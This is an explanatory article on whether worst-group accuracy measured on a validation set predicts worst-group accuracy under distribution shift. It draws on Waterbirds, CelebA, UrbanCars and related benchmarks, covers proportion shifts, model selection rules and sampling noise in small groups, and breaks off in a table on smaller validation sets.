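# Whether worst-group accuracy on a validation set predicts worst-group accuracy on out-of-distribution test data

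## Groups, worst-group accuracy and what it would mean to predict it

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is a classifier's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst. A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. To compute its WGA, researchers sort labelled examples into groups, calculate the share of correct predictions in each group, and take the lowest. They use this measure because a classifier can be right about nearly all test examples, and so have high average accuracy, while still failing on many members of a small group.

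Developers also use WGA to choose between models. They usually train many versions of a classifier, score each one on labelled examples held out of training (the validation set) and keep the version with the best score. When they care about small groups, that score is often WGA. The chosen model is then used on data that may differ from the validation set, such as satellite images from later years or X-rays from another hospital. How well validation WGA predicts WGA on the new data depends on what has changed and on what one wants the figure to predict.

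### Groups and their worst member

The usual example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted each bird onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest), and set the task of telling waterbirds from landbirds. Two kinds of bird on two kinds of background make four groups. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the groups differ greatly in size. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and only 56 waterbirds on land. (Copies of the dataset vary a little. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists 3,486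 and 1,069 for the two large groups.)

The link between background and bird is a spurious correlation, meaning it holds in the training data but may not hold in later data. A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water, and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 95% of the training images. It is wrong on every image of a waterbird against land or a landbird against water.

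A group is any subset of the data defined by an attribute, by the label or by both. Including the label often matters. CivilComments, a set of online comments that human raters marked as toxic or not, is used to test whether a classifier wrongly treats the mention of, for example, a religion as a sign of toxicity. In *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) crossed eight identities with the two labels to get 16 groups. They point out that with only eight groups, two identities could have equal accuracy even if the classifier flagged harmless comments about one and missed toxic comments about the other.

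For a classifier f, write Acc_g(f) for the share of examples in group g that f labels correctly. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, give the definition that the field still uses:

WGA(f) = min over all groups g of Acc_g(f)

This formula does not depend on group size, so 56 waterbirds on land count as much as 3,498 landbirds on land, and the background rule above has a WGA of zero.

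WGA is a minimum over groups, so it depends on how the groups are defined. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a study of image datasets with adjustable numbers of groups, notes that adding groups can lower WGA but never raise it. The same is true of splitting a group, because the group's accuracy is an average over its parts and at least one part must be at or below that average. If one model has a WGA of 80% over four groups and another has 75% over 16, these figures therefore don't show which model is better. Validation and test WGA are comparable only if both use the same group definitions.

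WGA is the accuracy of the worst group, whereas a fairness gap is the difference in error rate between two groups. A classifier with error rates of 30% in both groups has no gap and a WGA of 70%. Another with error rates of 5% and 20% has a gap of 15 points and a WGA of 80%. Which classifier is preferable is a separate question from whether either measure carries over to different data.

### Training a model and choosing one

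Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The training procedure looks for the model parameters with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where the loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the correct label. On Waterbirds the 56 waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of that average. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average with the worst group's loss:

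ERM: minimise the average loss over all training examples

Group DRO: minimise the largest of the groups' average losses

Neither procedure removes the need for held-out data. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM until it reached 100% accuracy in every group of the Waterbirds training images. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group. Group DRO under the same standard settings also reached 100% in every training group, and its accuracy in the worst test group was 76.9%. Training accuracy was therefore no guide to which model would do better in the worst test group, or to how far each would fall short on rare groups.

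Developers therefore compare models on a validation set. Model selection here means any choice made by a validation score, whether between training methods, hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust by itself) or checkpoints (copies of one model saved at different points in training). Sagawa and colleagues ran a wider search in which they chose the stopping point by validation WGA. ERM reached 63.7% accuracy in the worst test group and group DRO reached 91.4%, while average accuracy was 97.0% for ERM and 93.5% for group DRO. A developer who chose between these two models by average accuracy would pick ERM, gaining 3.5 points on average but losing almost 28 in the worst group. This is the main argument for selecting by WGA.

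Those networks date from 2019, and scores have improved since then. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) presents a method for vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. The method keeps WGA on Waterbirds above 90% even when every training bird appears on its matching background. The selection rule has changed less. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) chooses hyperparameters and the stopping point by the highest validation WGA, and cites the 2019 work as precedent.

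In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the rule in a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, for which they trained over 10,000 models. For each method, they tried 16 random hyperparameter settings, kept the one with the best validation score and repeated the training with three random seeds. When the validation data had no group labels, they treated each class as a group, so WGA was the accuracy of the worst class.

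They also used oracle selection, which means choosing a model by its test score. No developer can do this honestly, because the test set stands for data that have not yet arrived. The gap in test score between a model chosen this way and one chosen by a realistic rule measures how much is lost by selecting without the test data.

### When the test data differ

Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. OOD is a broad term, and for WGA it helps to divide it. Koh and colleagues describe a dataset as a mixture of domains, such as regions or hospitals. Each domain d has its own distribution of examples P_d and a weight q_d, the share of the data that comes from it:

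P_train = sum over d of q_d(train) × P_d

P_test = sum over d of q_d(test) × P_d

If the domains are the groups and only the weights change, the shift is a proportion shift. Some groups become more common and others rarer, while the examples within each group follow the same distribution as before. A within-group shift changes the distributions P_d. For example, satellite images of Africa from 2010 and from 2017 both belong to the group "Africa", but the later ones show new buildings, and a new satellite took some of them. Real shifts can combine both kinds.

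Four datasets recur in the evidence. The task in Waterbirds is to identify the type of bird in an image despite a misleading background. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Its smallest training group is blond men, who appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 images. In CivilComments, online comments are labelled as toxic or not, and the 16 groups described above overlap because one comment can mention several identities. FMoW (Functional Map of the World) contains satellite images labelled with one of 62 building or land-use categories, and its groups are five world regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still treats the first three as standard benchmarks.

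The four datasets differ in how useful they are for studying prediction under shift. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues placed half of each kind of bird on land and half on water in both the validation and test sets, so the validation set is OOD relative to the training set but hardly differs from the test set. For CivilComments, Koh and colleagues randomly assigned whole articles, with their comments, to training, validation and test. On either dataset, we would expect validation WGA and test WGA to agree closely because the two sets are samples of nearly the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a model will perform after deployment.

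FMoW is a harder case. Its training images date from before 2013 and its OOD test images from 2016 onwards, and both sets include all five regions. Koh and colleagues supply two validation sets, one of 11,483 images from the training years and one of 19,915 images from the years between training and test. "Validation WGA" on FMoW can therefore refer to either set, so anyone making a claim about its predictive value has to specify which one they mean.

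### Three meanings of "predicts"

The statement that validation WGA predicts test WGA can mean three things. The first is that the level carries over, so a model with 84% on validation will have about 84% on the test data. A hospital with a minimum standard for every patient group needs this. The second is that the ranking of models carries over, so the model with the highest validation WGA also has the highest test WGA. This is enough for a developer choosing one of ten candidate models to release. The third is that the same group stays worst, which matters to somebody deciding which group to collect more data for.

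None of the claims implies the others. Suppose three models have validation WGAs of 80, 70 and 60 and test WGAs of 50, 40 and 30. Validation WGA ranks the models correctly but overestimates each test WGA by 30 points. Now suppose two models have validation WGAs of 80 and 81 and test WGAs of 81 and 80. Each level is right to within a point, but the ranking reverses (though this hardly matters, since choosing the wrong model loses only one point). Waterbirds on land might remain the worst group for two models while one loses 5 points on that group and the other loses 20, so the ranking may or may not change.

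The claims also call for different measurements. Testing the claim about level requires the difference between test WGA and validation WGA. Testing the claim about ranking requires several models, and either the correlation between their validation and test WGA or the shortfall in test WGA relative to oracle selection. The correlation can be high over a wide range of models even when selecting by validation WGA gives a poor choice among the best few, so the shortfall is closer to what a developer wants to know.

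### Splitting the change into two parts

A piece of plain algebra shows where a difference in level comes from. For a given model, let v be the worst group on the validation data and t the worst group on the test data. Then WGA_val equals Acc_val(v), and WGA_test equals Acc_test(t). Subtract one from the other, then add and subtract Acc_test(v), the test accuracy of the group that was worst on validation:

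WGA_test − WGA_val = [Acc_test(v) − Acc_val(v)] + [Acc_test(t) − Acc_test(v)]

The first bracket is the change in accuracy within the validation-worst group, which can be positive or negative. The second bracket is the effect of a worst-group switch, which occurs when the worst group on the test data differs from the worst group on the validation data. This bracket is never positive, because t has the lowest test accuracy of all groups, including v. It is zero when there is no switch.

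So a developer who measures only the validation-worst group on the new data will never underestimate the model's WGA there, and may overestimate it badly. The two brackets can also cancel. If a model scores 80 and 85 on two groups in validation and 88 and 80 on the test data, the first bracket is +8 and the second is −8, so its WGA is 80 both times. The WGA is the same only by luck, and anyone still collecting data for the first group is no longer working on the worst group.

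The equation assumes that group v exists in the test data. If the groups are hospitals and the test data come from a new hospital, as in one *WILDS* dataset, Acc_test(v) has no value and the split is impossible. Group t, however, can be one that appears only in the test data. The equation also assumes that accuracies are known exactly, but accuracies measured on small groups have sampling error. If two groups tie for worst on validation, either can be v, and the choice can change the two bracketed terms but not their sum.

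Here is an invented case with two models and three groups. All figures are percentages.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, validation | 95 | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Model B, validation | 93 | 84 | 86 | 84 |
| Model A, test | 90 | 76 | 82 | 76 |
| Model B, test | 90 | 81 | 70 | 70 |

A developer who selects by validation WGA chooses model B, which scores 84 to model A's 80. Oracle selection would have chosen model A, whose test WGA of 76 is 6 points higher than model B's 70.

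Group 2 is the worst group for both models on validation. It stays the worst for model A on the test data, where the model's WGA falls 4 points, from 80 to 76, entirely because its accuracy on that group falls. Model B's accuracy on group 2 falls by only 3 points, from 84 to 81, but its accuracy on group 3 drops from 86 to 70, making group 3 its worst group. Of the 14-point fall in model B's WGA, 3 points come from lower accuracy on group 2 and 11 from the switch to group 3. Model B still leads on group 2, 81 to 76, so the switch accounts for the whole reversal. Because only one of the models switched on identical data, the worst group depends on both the model and the dataset.

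The example also shows why a large fall in accuracy need not change the ranking of the models. Model B led by 4 points on validation but lost 10 points more than model A, so it ended up 6 points behind. If both models had lost 14 points, model B would still have been the right choice.

If the validation and test sets have the same groups, WGA cannot change by more than the largest change in any group's accuracy. A proportion shift does not change any group's true accuracy, so it does not change true WGA. Under other shifts, a model that leads by 4 points on validation will still lead on test if every group's accuracy changes by less than 2 points in both models. In the example, every group's accuracy changed by at least 3 points in both models.

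## Shifts that change only the proportions of the groups

A model's WGA does not change when only the proportions of the groups change. This is the one kind of shift for which validation WGA comes with a guarantee, and the proof is short. Suppose the test data are a mixture of the validation groups in which group g has weight β_g, where the weights are zero or more and add up to 1. The model's average accuracy on the test data is then

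Acc_test = sum over all groups g of β_g × Acc_g

A weighted average is never lower than the smallest number in it, so

Acc_test ≥ min over all groups g of Acc_g = WGA_val

Validation WGA is therefore a lower bound on average accuracy for every mixture of the groups. Average accuracy equals this bound when all the weight falls on the model's worst group, so no higher bound would hold for every mixture. Sagawa and colleagues built group DRO on the same fact, stated for losses. The highest expected loss over all mixtures equals the loss of the worst group, so training that minimises the worst group's loss also minimises the highest expected loss the model can have on any mixture.

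Test WGA is the minimum of the same accuracies, so it equals validation WGA whatever the weights are, as long as every group keeps some weight. (If the worst group vanishes from the test data, WGA can only stay the same or rise.) The ranking of models also stays the same, as does each model's worst group. A developer who knew every group's accuracy exactly could select by validation WGA and do as well as with oracle selection.

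### What happens to average accuracy

Average accuracy, by contrast, can change when the group proportions change. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained a network on Waterbirds by ERM and reported its test accuracy in each group: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 73.3% for landbirds on water, 72.6% for waterbirds on land and 96.3% for waterbirds on water. The table below applies four sets of weights to those accuracies. All figures are percentages, and the columns named after groups give each group's share of the data.

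| Mixture | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Average accuracy | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the training set | 73.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 22.0 | 97.3 | 72.6 |
| As in the test set | 38.9 | 38.9 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 85.9 | 72.6 |
| Training set with backgrounds swapped | 3.8 | 73.0 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 72.6 |
| Waterbirds on land only | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

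Swapping the backgrounds lowers the model's average accuracy by 23 points, although its accuracy does not fall on any kind of image. The first row also helps explain how average accuracy is reported on Waterbirds. The test set is balanced by background, so Sagawa and colleagues weight the group accuracies by the training proportions. Liu and colleagues report 97.3% for this network, which matches that weighted average, but the network classifies about 86% of the test images correctly.

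The floor matters when a developer compares models. Liu and colleagues also trained a model with a lower average accuracy on the training mixture than the ERM network (93.3%) but a higher WGA (86.7%). With the backgrounds swapped, the ERM network scores 74.4%, while the other model can't score below 86.7% because its accuracy is at least that high in every group. On the training mixture, ERM is 4 points better. The guarantee is useful to a developer who doesn't know what mixture to expect, but one who is sure the proportions will stay the same has a reason to keep ERM.

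Proportion shifts can be drastic, as the swapped backgrounds show, and they cover much of what researchers mean by a change in the data. Yang and colleagues define the test distribution as a mixture with unknown weights, just as above, and sort such changes into four basic types. Three of them alter only the weights of groups that were already in the training data: a spurious correlation disappears, a rare attribute becomes common, or a rare class becomes common. (Attributes wholly absent from training, their remaining type, raise the question of whether a different group becomes the worst.)

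The floor applies to accuracy but not to precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. On the training mixture, 93.5% of the ERM network's "waterbird" predictions are correct. With the backgrounds swapped, only 46.8% are, because the many landbirds on water now account for most of the false positives. WGA is 72.6% in both cases. Yang and colleagues also found, on the datasets they plotted, that models with higher WGA tended to have lower precision on their worst class. A hospital that cares how often a positive result is right therefore needs a separate precision figure that accounts for the new proportions.

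### What the guarantee assumes

Every group in the test data must also be in the validation set. A group missing from the validation set may have lower accuracy than all the measured groups, and then neither the floor nor the equality holds. A group does not need to have occurred in training.

The examples inside each group must also follow the same distribution as before, and whether they do depends on how finely the developer has divided the data into groups. The waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset include gulls, pelicans and mallards. Suppose a model is better at recognising mallards than gulls, and gulls become more common among the waterbirds on land. The model's accuracy on that group falls, although its accuracy on each species is unchanged. With four groups, this is a within-group shift. If the developer had made each combination of species and background a separate group, the same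 change would be a proportion shift and WGA would not change.

Group labels have to be correct. If some are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to whether the model classifies an image correctly, each labelled group is a mixture of true groups. Its accuracy is then at least that of the worst true group, so the measured WGA can be too high but not too low. On CelebA, Liu and colleagues' ERM network correctly classified 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women. If a fifth of the images labelled as blond men actually showed blond women, the group's measured accuracy would be 55.6%. That figure would also change with the group proportions, because more blond women in the data would mean more of them mislabelled as men.

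Most of the evidence on wrong group labels comes from training. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment with group DRO but replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. The resulting model's WGA over the four original groups was 78.9%, against 86.7% for group DRO with the correct attribute and 37.8% for ERM. The approximate groups kept most of group DRO's gain over ERM, but the experiment did not test model selection with wrong labels. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, note that the Waterbirds benchmark contains known labelling errors. Because the type of bird is part of the group, an image with the wrong bird label is also in the wrong group.

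Finally, the accuracies must be exact. A validation set gives only estimates, which are least precise for small groups, and these are often the worst groups. Sampling error (covered in the next section) is the only reason selecting by validation WGA could fall short of oracle selection under a pure proportion shift with correct group labels.

### Tuning by average accuracy and by worst-group accuracy

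Liu and colleagues tested how much the choice of validation score matters for methods that train without group labels. Their method, Just Train Twice (JTT), first trains a model by ERM for a limited number of epochs (passes through the data) and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second model with more weight on those examples. This should help the groups on which ERM does poorly if the mistakes come largely from them. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training images but 19.1% of the mistakes.

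Besides the usual settings such as the learning rate, JTT requires choosing the length of the first training run and the extra weight on the mistakes. The researchers tuned JTT and two other methods twice, once by average validation accuracy and once by validation WGA. The other methods were CVaR DRO, which minimises the average loss over the fraction of training examples with the highest loss, and Learning from Failure (LfF), which trains a deliberately biased model alongside a second model and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased one. The table shows test WGA in per cent.

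| Method | Waterbirds, tuned by average | Waterbirds, tuned by WGA | CelebA, tuned by average | CelebA, tuned by WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Tuning by validation worst-group accuracy (WGA) beat tuning by average accuracy in all six comparisons, by 14 to 53 points. The selection rule mattered more than the method. Plain ERM tuned by validation WGA reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, higher than any of the three special methods tuned by average accuracy.

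Tuning by average accuracy gave lower WGA because it typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large model weights. The resulting models fit the training data closely, which does little harm to average accuracy but a great deal to accuracy on rare groups. JTT was also sensitive to its own settings. On Waterbirds, WGA was high when the first run lasted 40 to 60 epochs and fell when it was shorter or longer. A developer can't find that range using a validation score that small groups barely affect. Tuning by WGA kept its advantage when the validation sets were cut to a tenth of their size, though sampling error limits how small they can be.

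### Selecting without group labels

Labelling groups costs money even on a small validation set, and developers may not know which attributes matter. Yang and colleagues therefore tested how well one can select a model using only class labels. As part of their comparison of training methods, they studied when to stop training. They tracked various validation scores throughout each run, took the checkpoint with the best value of each score, and compared its test WGA with that of the checkpoint an oracle would have chosen.

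The detailed results cover six datasets, including the familiar CelebA and CivilComments. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays from Stanford and Boston, respectively. MIMICNotes contains clinical notes from which a model predicts whether the patient dies, and MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs. The table gives the average loss of test WGA relative to the oracle, in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies. F1 combines precision with the share of a class that the model finds, and AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive examples above negative ones.

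| Validation score | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MIMIC-CXR | MIMICNotes | MetaShift | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Smallest gap between classes | 6.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Worst-class F1 | 13.4 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
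| Overall AUROC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy lost 1.8 points on average, while overall accuracy lost 15.0. The difference is greatest where one class is rare. Overall accuracy lost between 13.7 and 30.9 points on the four datasets that Yang and colleagues list as having unequal classes (CelebA, CheXpert, CivilComments and MIMICNotes), and 5.1 and 1.9 points on the other two. A model can have high overall accuracy despite doing poorly on a rare class, but its worst-class accuracy will then be low. Worst-class accuracy may therefore succeed here more because it reflects poor performance on rare classes than because it is sensitive to spurious attributes.

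There is a simple relation between worst-class accuracy and WGA when each group combines a class with an attribute. The accuracy of a class is a weighted average over its groups:

Acc_class(y) = sum over attributes a of (share of a within class y) × Acc_(a,y)

Worst-class accuracy is thus never below WGA on the same data. How closely it follows WGA depends on the worst group's share of its class. In the Waterbirds validation set, half the waterbirds are on land, so a model that gains 10 points on that group gains 5 on waterbirds as a class, and its worst-class accuracy is likely to rise.

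CelebA is much less favourable. LaBonte and colleagues count 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women in its validation set, so men make up 6% of the blond class. If the ERM network with 47.2% accuracy on blond men and 89.1% on blond women had the same accuracies on the validation images, its accuracy on the blond class would be 86.6%, nearly 40 points above its WGA. A gain of 10 points on blond men would raise the class accuracy by only 0.6 points, and a loss of less than one point on blond women would cancel it.

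This probably explains why CelebA shows the largest loss for worst-class accuracy, 5.0 points. The spread around that mean is 6.3, and because no rule can beat the oracle, some runs must have lost much more than 5 points. A comparison of JTT results on CelebA also suggests that selecting by worst-class accuracy lowers test WGA. Yang and colleagues got 48.3% when they trained JTT without group labels and selected by worst-class accuracy, whereas Liu and colleagues got 81.1% by tuning on validation WGA. The two teams searched different settings, so the selection rule may not account for the whole gap.

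Averaged over datasets, the penalty for removing the group labels from the validation data and selecting by worst-class accuracy was much smaller, at less than 2 points of test WGA across all the methods. Worst-class accuracy is therefore a sensible choice for a developer without group labels, but it does not come with the guarantee, because the proportions of attributes within a class can change. If classes are treated as the groups, that is a within-group shift. For example, if men rose from 6% to half of the blond images, the network's accuracy on the blond class would drop from 86.6% to about 68%, while its WGA would stay at 47.2%.

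### The same validation images with different weights

In the experiments so far, the competing scores differ in several respects. *GRIT*, by Bai, Currie and colleagues, compares scores that differ only in the weights of the groups. It uses UrbanCars, a set of composite images in which a model has to tell urban cars from country cars. The background and a second object in the picture mislead the model, since each matches the type of car in 95% of the training images. The images fall into eight groups, defined by the type of car, whether the background matches it, and whether the object matches it. Each type of car has 4,000 training images. Both the background and the object match in 3,610 of them, only the object matches in 190, only the background matches in another 190, and neither matches in 10. The validation and test sets each hold 125 images of every group.

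The proposed method, GRIT, learns what to ignore from pairs of images that show the same car with a different background or a different object. A pretrained network turns each image into 512 numbers, its features. GRIT finds the directions in which the features of paired images differ most, removes them, and trains a simple classifier on the rest. A competing method, prediction consistency, keeps all the directions but penalises the classifier for giving different outputs on the two images of a pair.

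The researchers selected settings and checkpoints by two rules, both applied to the same 1,000 validation images. The first was WGA over the eight groups. The second was average accuracy with the groups weighted as in training, so that for each type of car, images with both cues matching got 90.25% of the weight and images with neither matching got 0.25%. The table gives test WGA in per cent, averaged over ten training runs and, for methods that use pairs, over three collections of pairs.

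| Method and pairs | Selected by WGA | Selected by training-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.4 | 15.3 |
| ERM with GRIT's learning rate and weight penalty | 20.6 | 27.4 |
| Prediction consistency, 128 background and 128 object pairs | 68.3 | 29.9 |
| GRIT, 256 background pairs | 56.7 | 49.3 |
| GRIT, 128 background and 128 object pairs | 71.9 | 51.7 |
| GRIT, 54 background and 202 object pairs | 67.9 | 42.8 |
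| GRIT, 256 object pairs | 43.8 | 44.0 |

Compared with training-weighted selection, selecting by WGA added 20 points to GRIT with an even mix of pairs and 38 to prediction consistency. Training-weighted selection chose the weakest available penalty for prediction consistency in 12 of 15 cases, almost disabling the method. The choice of selection rule also changed which pairs performed better. The collection of 54 background and 202 object pairs beat background pairs alone by 11 points when selected by WGA, but was more than 6 points worse under training-weighted selection.

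However, selecting by WGA lowered accuracy on test data weighted like the training set. GRIT with the even mix scored 89.3% on that data, compared with 95.5% when the researchers selected by training-weighted accuracy. The better criterion again depends on whether the training set's group proportions will last.

Two rows show no benefit. With object pairs only, both rules gave about 44%. These models had learned to disregard the object but still relied on the background, as shown by their 53.9% accuracy under either rule when only the background was misleading. No selection rule can pick a robust model if none of the candidates is robust. The second exception is harder to explain. ERM with GRIT's learning rate and weight penalty did 7 points worse when selected by WGA. If the accuracies were exact and the images within each group followed the same distribution in validation and test, WGA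 would have picked the best checkpoint. One possible cause is sampling error, because 125 images per group is a small sample for choosing the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy out of 100. Another is that the validation and test images use different cars and backgrounds. Bai and colleagues do not test either explanation.

### Where the validation and test groups come from

In nearly all this evidence, the validation and test groups come from the same source. Sagawa and colleagues pooled the labelled data from MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs that a model labels as agreeing, contradicting or neutral, and split it at random. Yang and colleagues also split the Boston X-rays at random, with 5% for validation and 10% for testing, so both sets come from one hospital. In CelebA, the group proportions also hardly change, with blond men making up 0.9% of the training, validation and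 test images. The Waterbirds validation and test sets have matching proportions too.

Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the groups' proportions, so a result on one mixture holds for every other mixture of the same groups, with no need to test new proportions. But we can't infer from these experiments what happens when the X-rays come from another hospital or the photographs from a later year, because the examples within each group would then differ too.

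Waterbirds is also favourable because its validation set is balanced. Sagawa and colleagues could balance it because they made the images themselves, and they warn that tuning by WGA would be harder and noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data, which is what a developer would usually have. Researchers still select models by validation WGA. Bai and colleagues, whose paper cites work from 2026, used it to choose settings and checkpoints on UrbanCars and on their own version of Waterbirds, which keeps the original balanced validation set. The 2025 work on hierarchical ambiguity sets also uses validation WGA for selection.

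## How small groups make the validation figure noisy

Validation WGA can be several points away from test WGA even when both sets come from the same distribution. A validation set is a finite sample, so a group's measured accuracy differs by chance from its true accuracy, meaning the accuracy the model would have over all possible examples of that group. The standard error gives the typical size of this difference. For a group with true accuracy p and n independent examples it is

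standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The smallest validation groups in Waterbirds are waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water. *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *ExMap* (2024), two papers on training methods, both list 133 images in each group. If a model's true accuracy on one of these groups is 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 133), or 2.6 points. About 95% of samples of this size would give a measured accuracy between 85% and 95%, and a single image changes the figure by 0.75 points.

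Accuracy on a small group is noisy even when the validation set is large. CelebA has 19,867 validation images, but only 182 show blond men, so the ERM network's 47.2% accuracy on that group has a standard error of 3.7 points. Halving a standard error takes four times as many examples, and a group with 90% accuracy needs 900 examples to reach a standard error of one point.

The test figure has sampling error too. Waterbirds has 642 test images of waterbirds on land, which gives a standard error of 1.2 points at 90% accuracy. The difference between the validation and test accuracies then has a standard error of √(2.6² + 1.2²), about 2.9 points. A model could gain or lose 5 points on this group between the two sets without any distribution shift.

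### The lowest of several noisy accuracies

These errors average out to zero over many samples for a single group, but not for WGA. Measured WGA can never be higher than the measured accuracy of the truly worst group, and it is lower whenever another group happens to score below that one. Since the truly worst group's measured accuracy is correct on average, measured WGA is too low on average for a fixed model.

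Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in every group, so its true WGA is also 90%. The table gives its average measured WGA in per cent, calculated from the binomial distribution.

| Number of groups | 133 images per group | 33 images per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87.3 | 84.5 |
| 16 | 85.2 | 80.0 |
| 64 | 83.5 | 76.2 |

With 64 groups of 33 images, a model that is equally accurate on all groups appears to have a worst-group accuracy almost 14 points below its true value. *Stylized Meta-Album* gives a formula for this effect, in which the expected minimum across G groups is √(2 log G) standard deviations below the mean. The formula overstates this gap when there are few groups. For four groups it gives 1.67 standard deviations, but the correct value for normally distributed errors is 1.03.

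The bias also depends on how close the groups' accuracies are. It is largest when they are equal and disappears when one group is far behind. On CelebA, the ERM network's accuracy is over 40 points lower on blond men than on any other group, so sampling error will almost never make another group look worst.

On Waterbirds, by contrast, the ERM network scored 72.6% on waterbirds on land and 73.3% on landbirds on water. If these were the true accuracies, a validation set of the standard size would make landbirds on water look worse about 44% of the time, and measured WGA would average 71.2%. A developer using that set to decide which group to collect more data for would do little better than chance, even though neither group's true accuracy had changed between validation and test.

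Test groups are often larger, so measured worst-group accuracy can even rise from validation to test. If true accuracy were 90% in every group, measured worst-group accuracy with the actual Waterbirds group sizes would average just under 88% on validation and about 89% on test.

### Choosing the highest of many noisy scores

Model selection introduces an error in the opposite direction. The model with the highest validation WGA probably had favourable sampling errors, so its score is inflated compared with the other models' scores.

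Take several models that all have a true accuracy of 90% in each of four groups of 133 images, and assume that their errors are independent. The best score among them averages:

| Number of models compared | Average validation WGA of the winner (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3 |
| 10 | 90.1 |
| 50 | 91.2 |
| 500 | 92.3 |

Although all the models are equally good, the highest-scoring of 50 scores about 4 points more than a typical one. Fifty is a realistic number, since *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) compares training methods using 50 tuning runs. With ten models, the top score is almost exactly right because the two biases happen to cancel, but with more models it is too high.

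Real candidates are less independent than this because developers test them on the same images and the models make many of the same mistakes, particularly if they are checkpoints from one training run. This reduces both the inflation and the risk of choosing the wrong model. Suppose model A has a true WGA of 90% and model B 87%, and both have the same worst group, with 133 validation images. If their errors were independent, B would score higher about 22% of the time. If only A is right on 4% of the images and only B on 1%, that chance falls to about 6%. A validation set can therefore rank two similar models more reliably than it can measure the WGA of either.

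How much noise costs the developer depends on how much the candidates truly differ. Let τ be the standard deviation of their true WGAs and s the standard deviation of the sampling error in their scores. If both are normally distributed and the errors are independent, then on average

winner's true lead = winner's measured lead × τ² / (τ² + s²)

where a lead is the distance from the average candidate. Oracle selection would find the candidate with the largest true lead. Selecting by the noisy score achieves, on average, a fraction τ / √(τ² + s²) of that lead. The table uses the standard errors for 90% accuracy.

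| Spread of true WGAs (τ) | 133 images in the worst group | 33 images in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 61% | 36% |
| 10 points | 97% | 89% |

A small validation set can therefore reject poor settings when the settings differ by tens of points, but it is a weak guide to which of several good ones is best. In this calculation, trying more candidates still raises the winner's true WGA on average, but its validation score rises faster and its shortfall relative to the oracle grows.

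### Experiments with smaller validation sets

Two teams have measured how shrinking the validation set affects the selected model. Liu and colleagues did so for JTT, their two-stage training method. Li, Liu and Hu (2023), in *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, did so for a related method called BAM. In its first stage, BAM adds a separate adjustable term for each training example to the network's output. These terms fit the hard examples, so the network learns mainly the easy pattern, such as the background. BAM then continues training the same network with extra weight on the examples it got wrong.

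The table gives test WGA in per cent. The image counts in the second column are based on the assumption that the researchers reduced every Waterbirds group by the same proportion.

| Share of validation set | Images in each of the two smallest Waterbirds groups | JTT, Waterbirds | BAM, Waterbirds | JTT, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 133 | 86.7 | 89.8 | 81.1 |
| 20% | 27 | 84.0 | 89.1 | 81.1 |
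| 10% | 13 | 86.9 | 88.4 | 81.1 |
| 5% | 7 | 76.0 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

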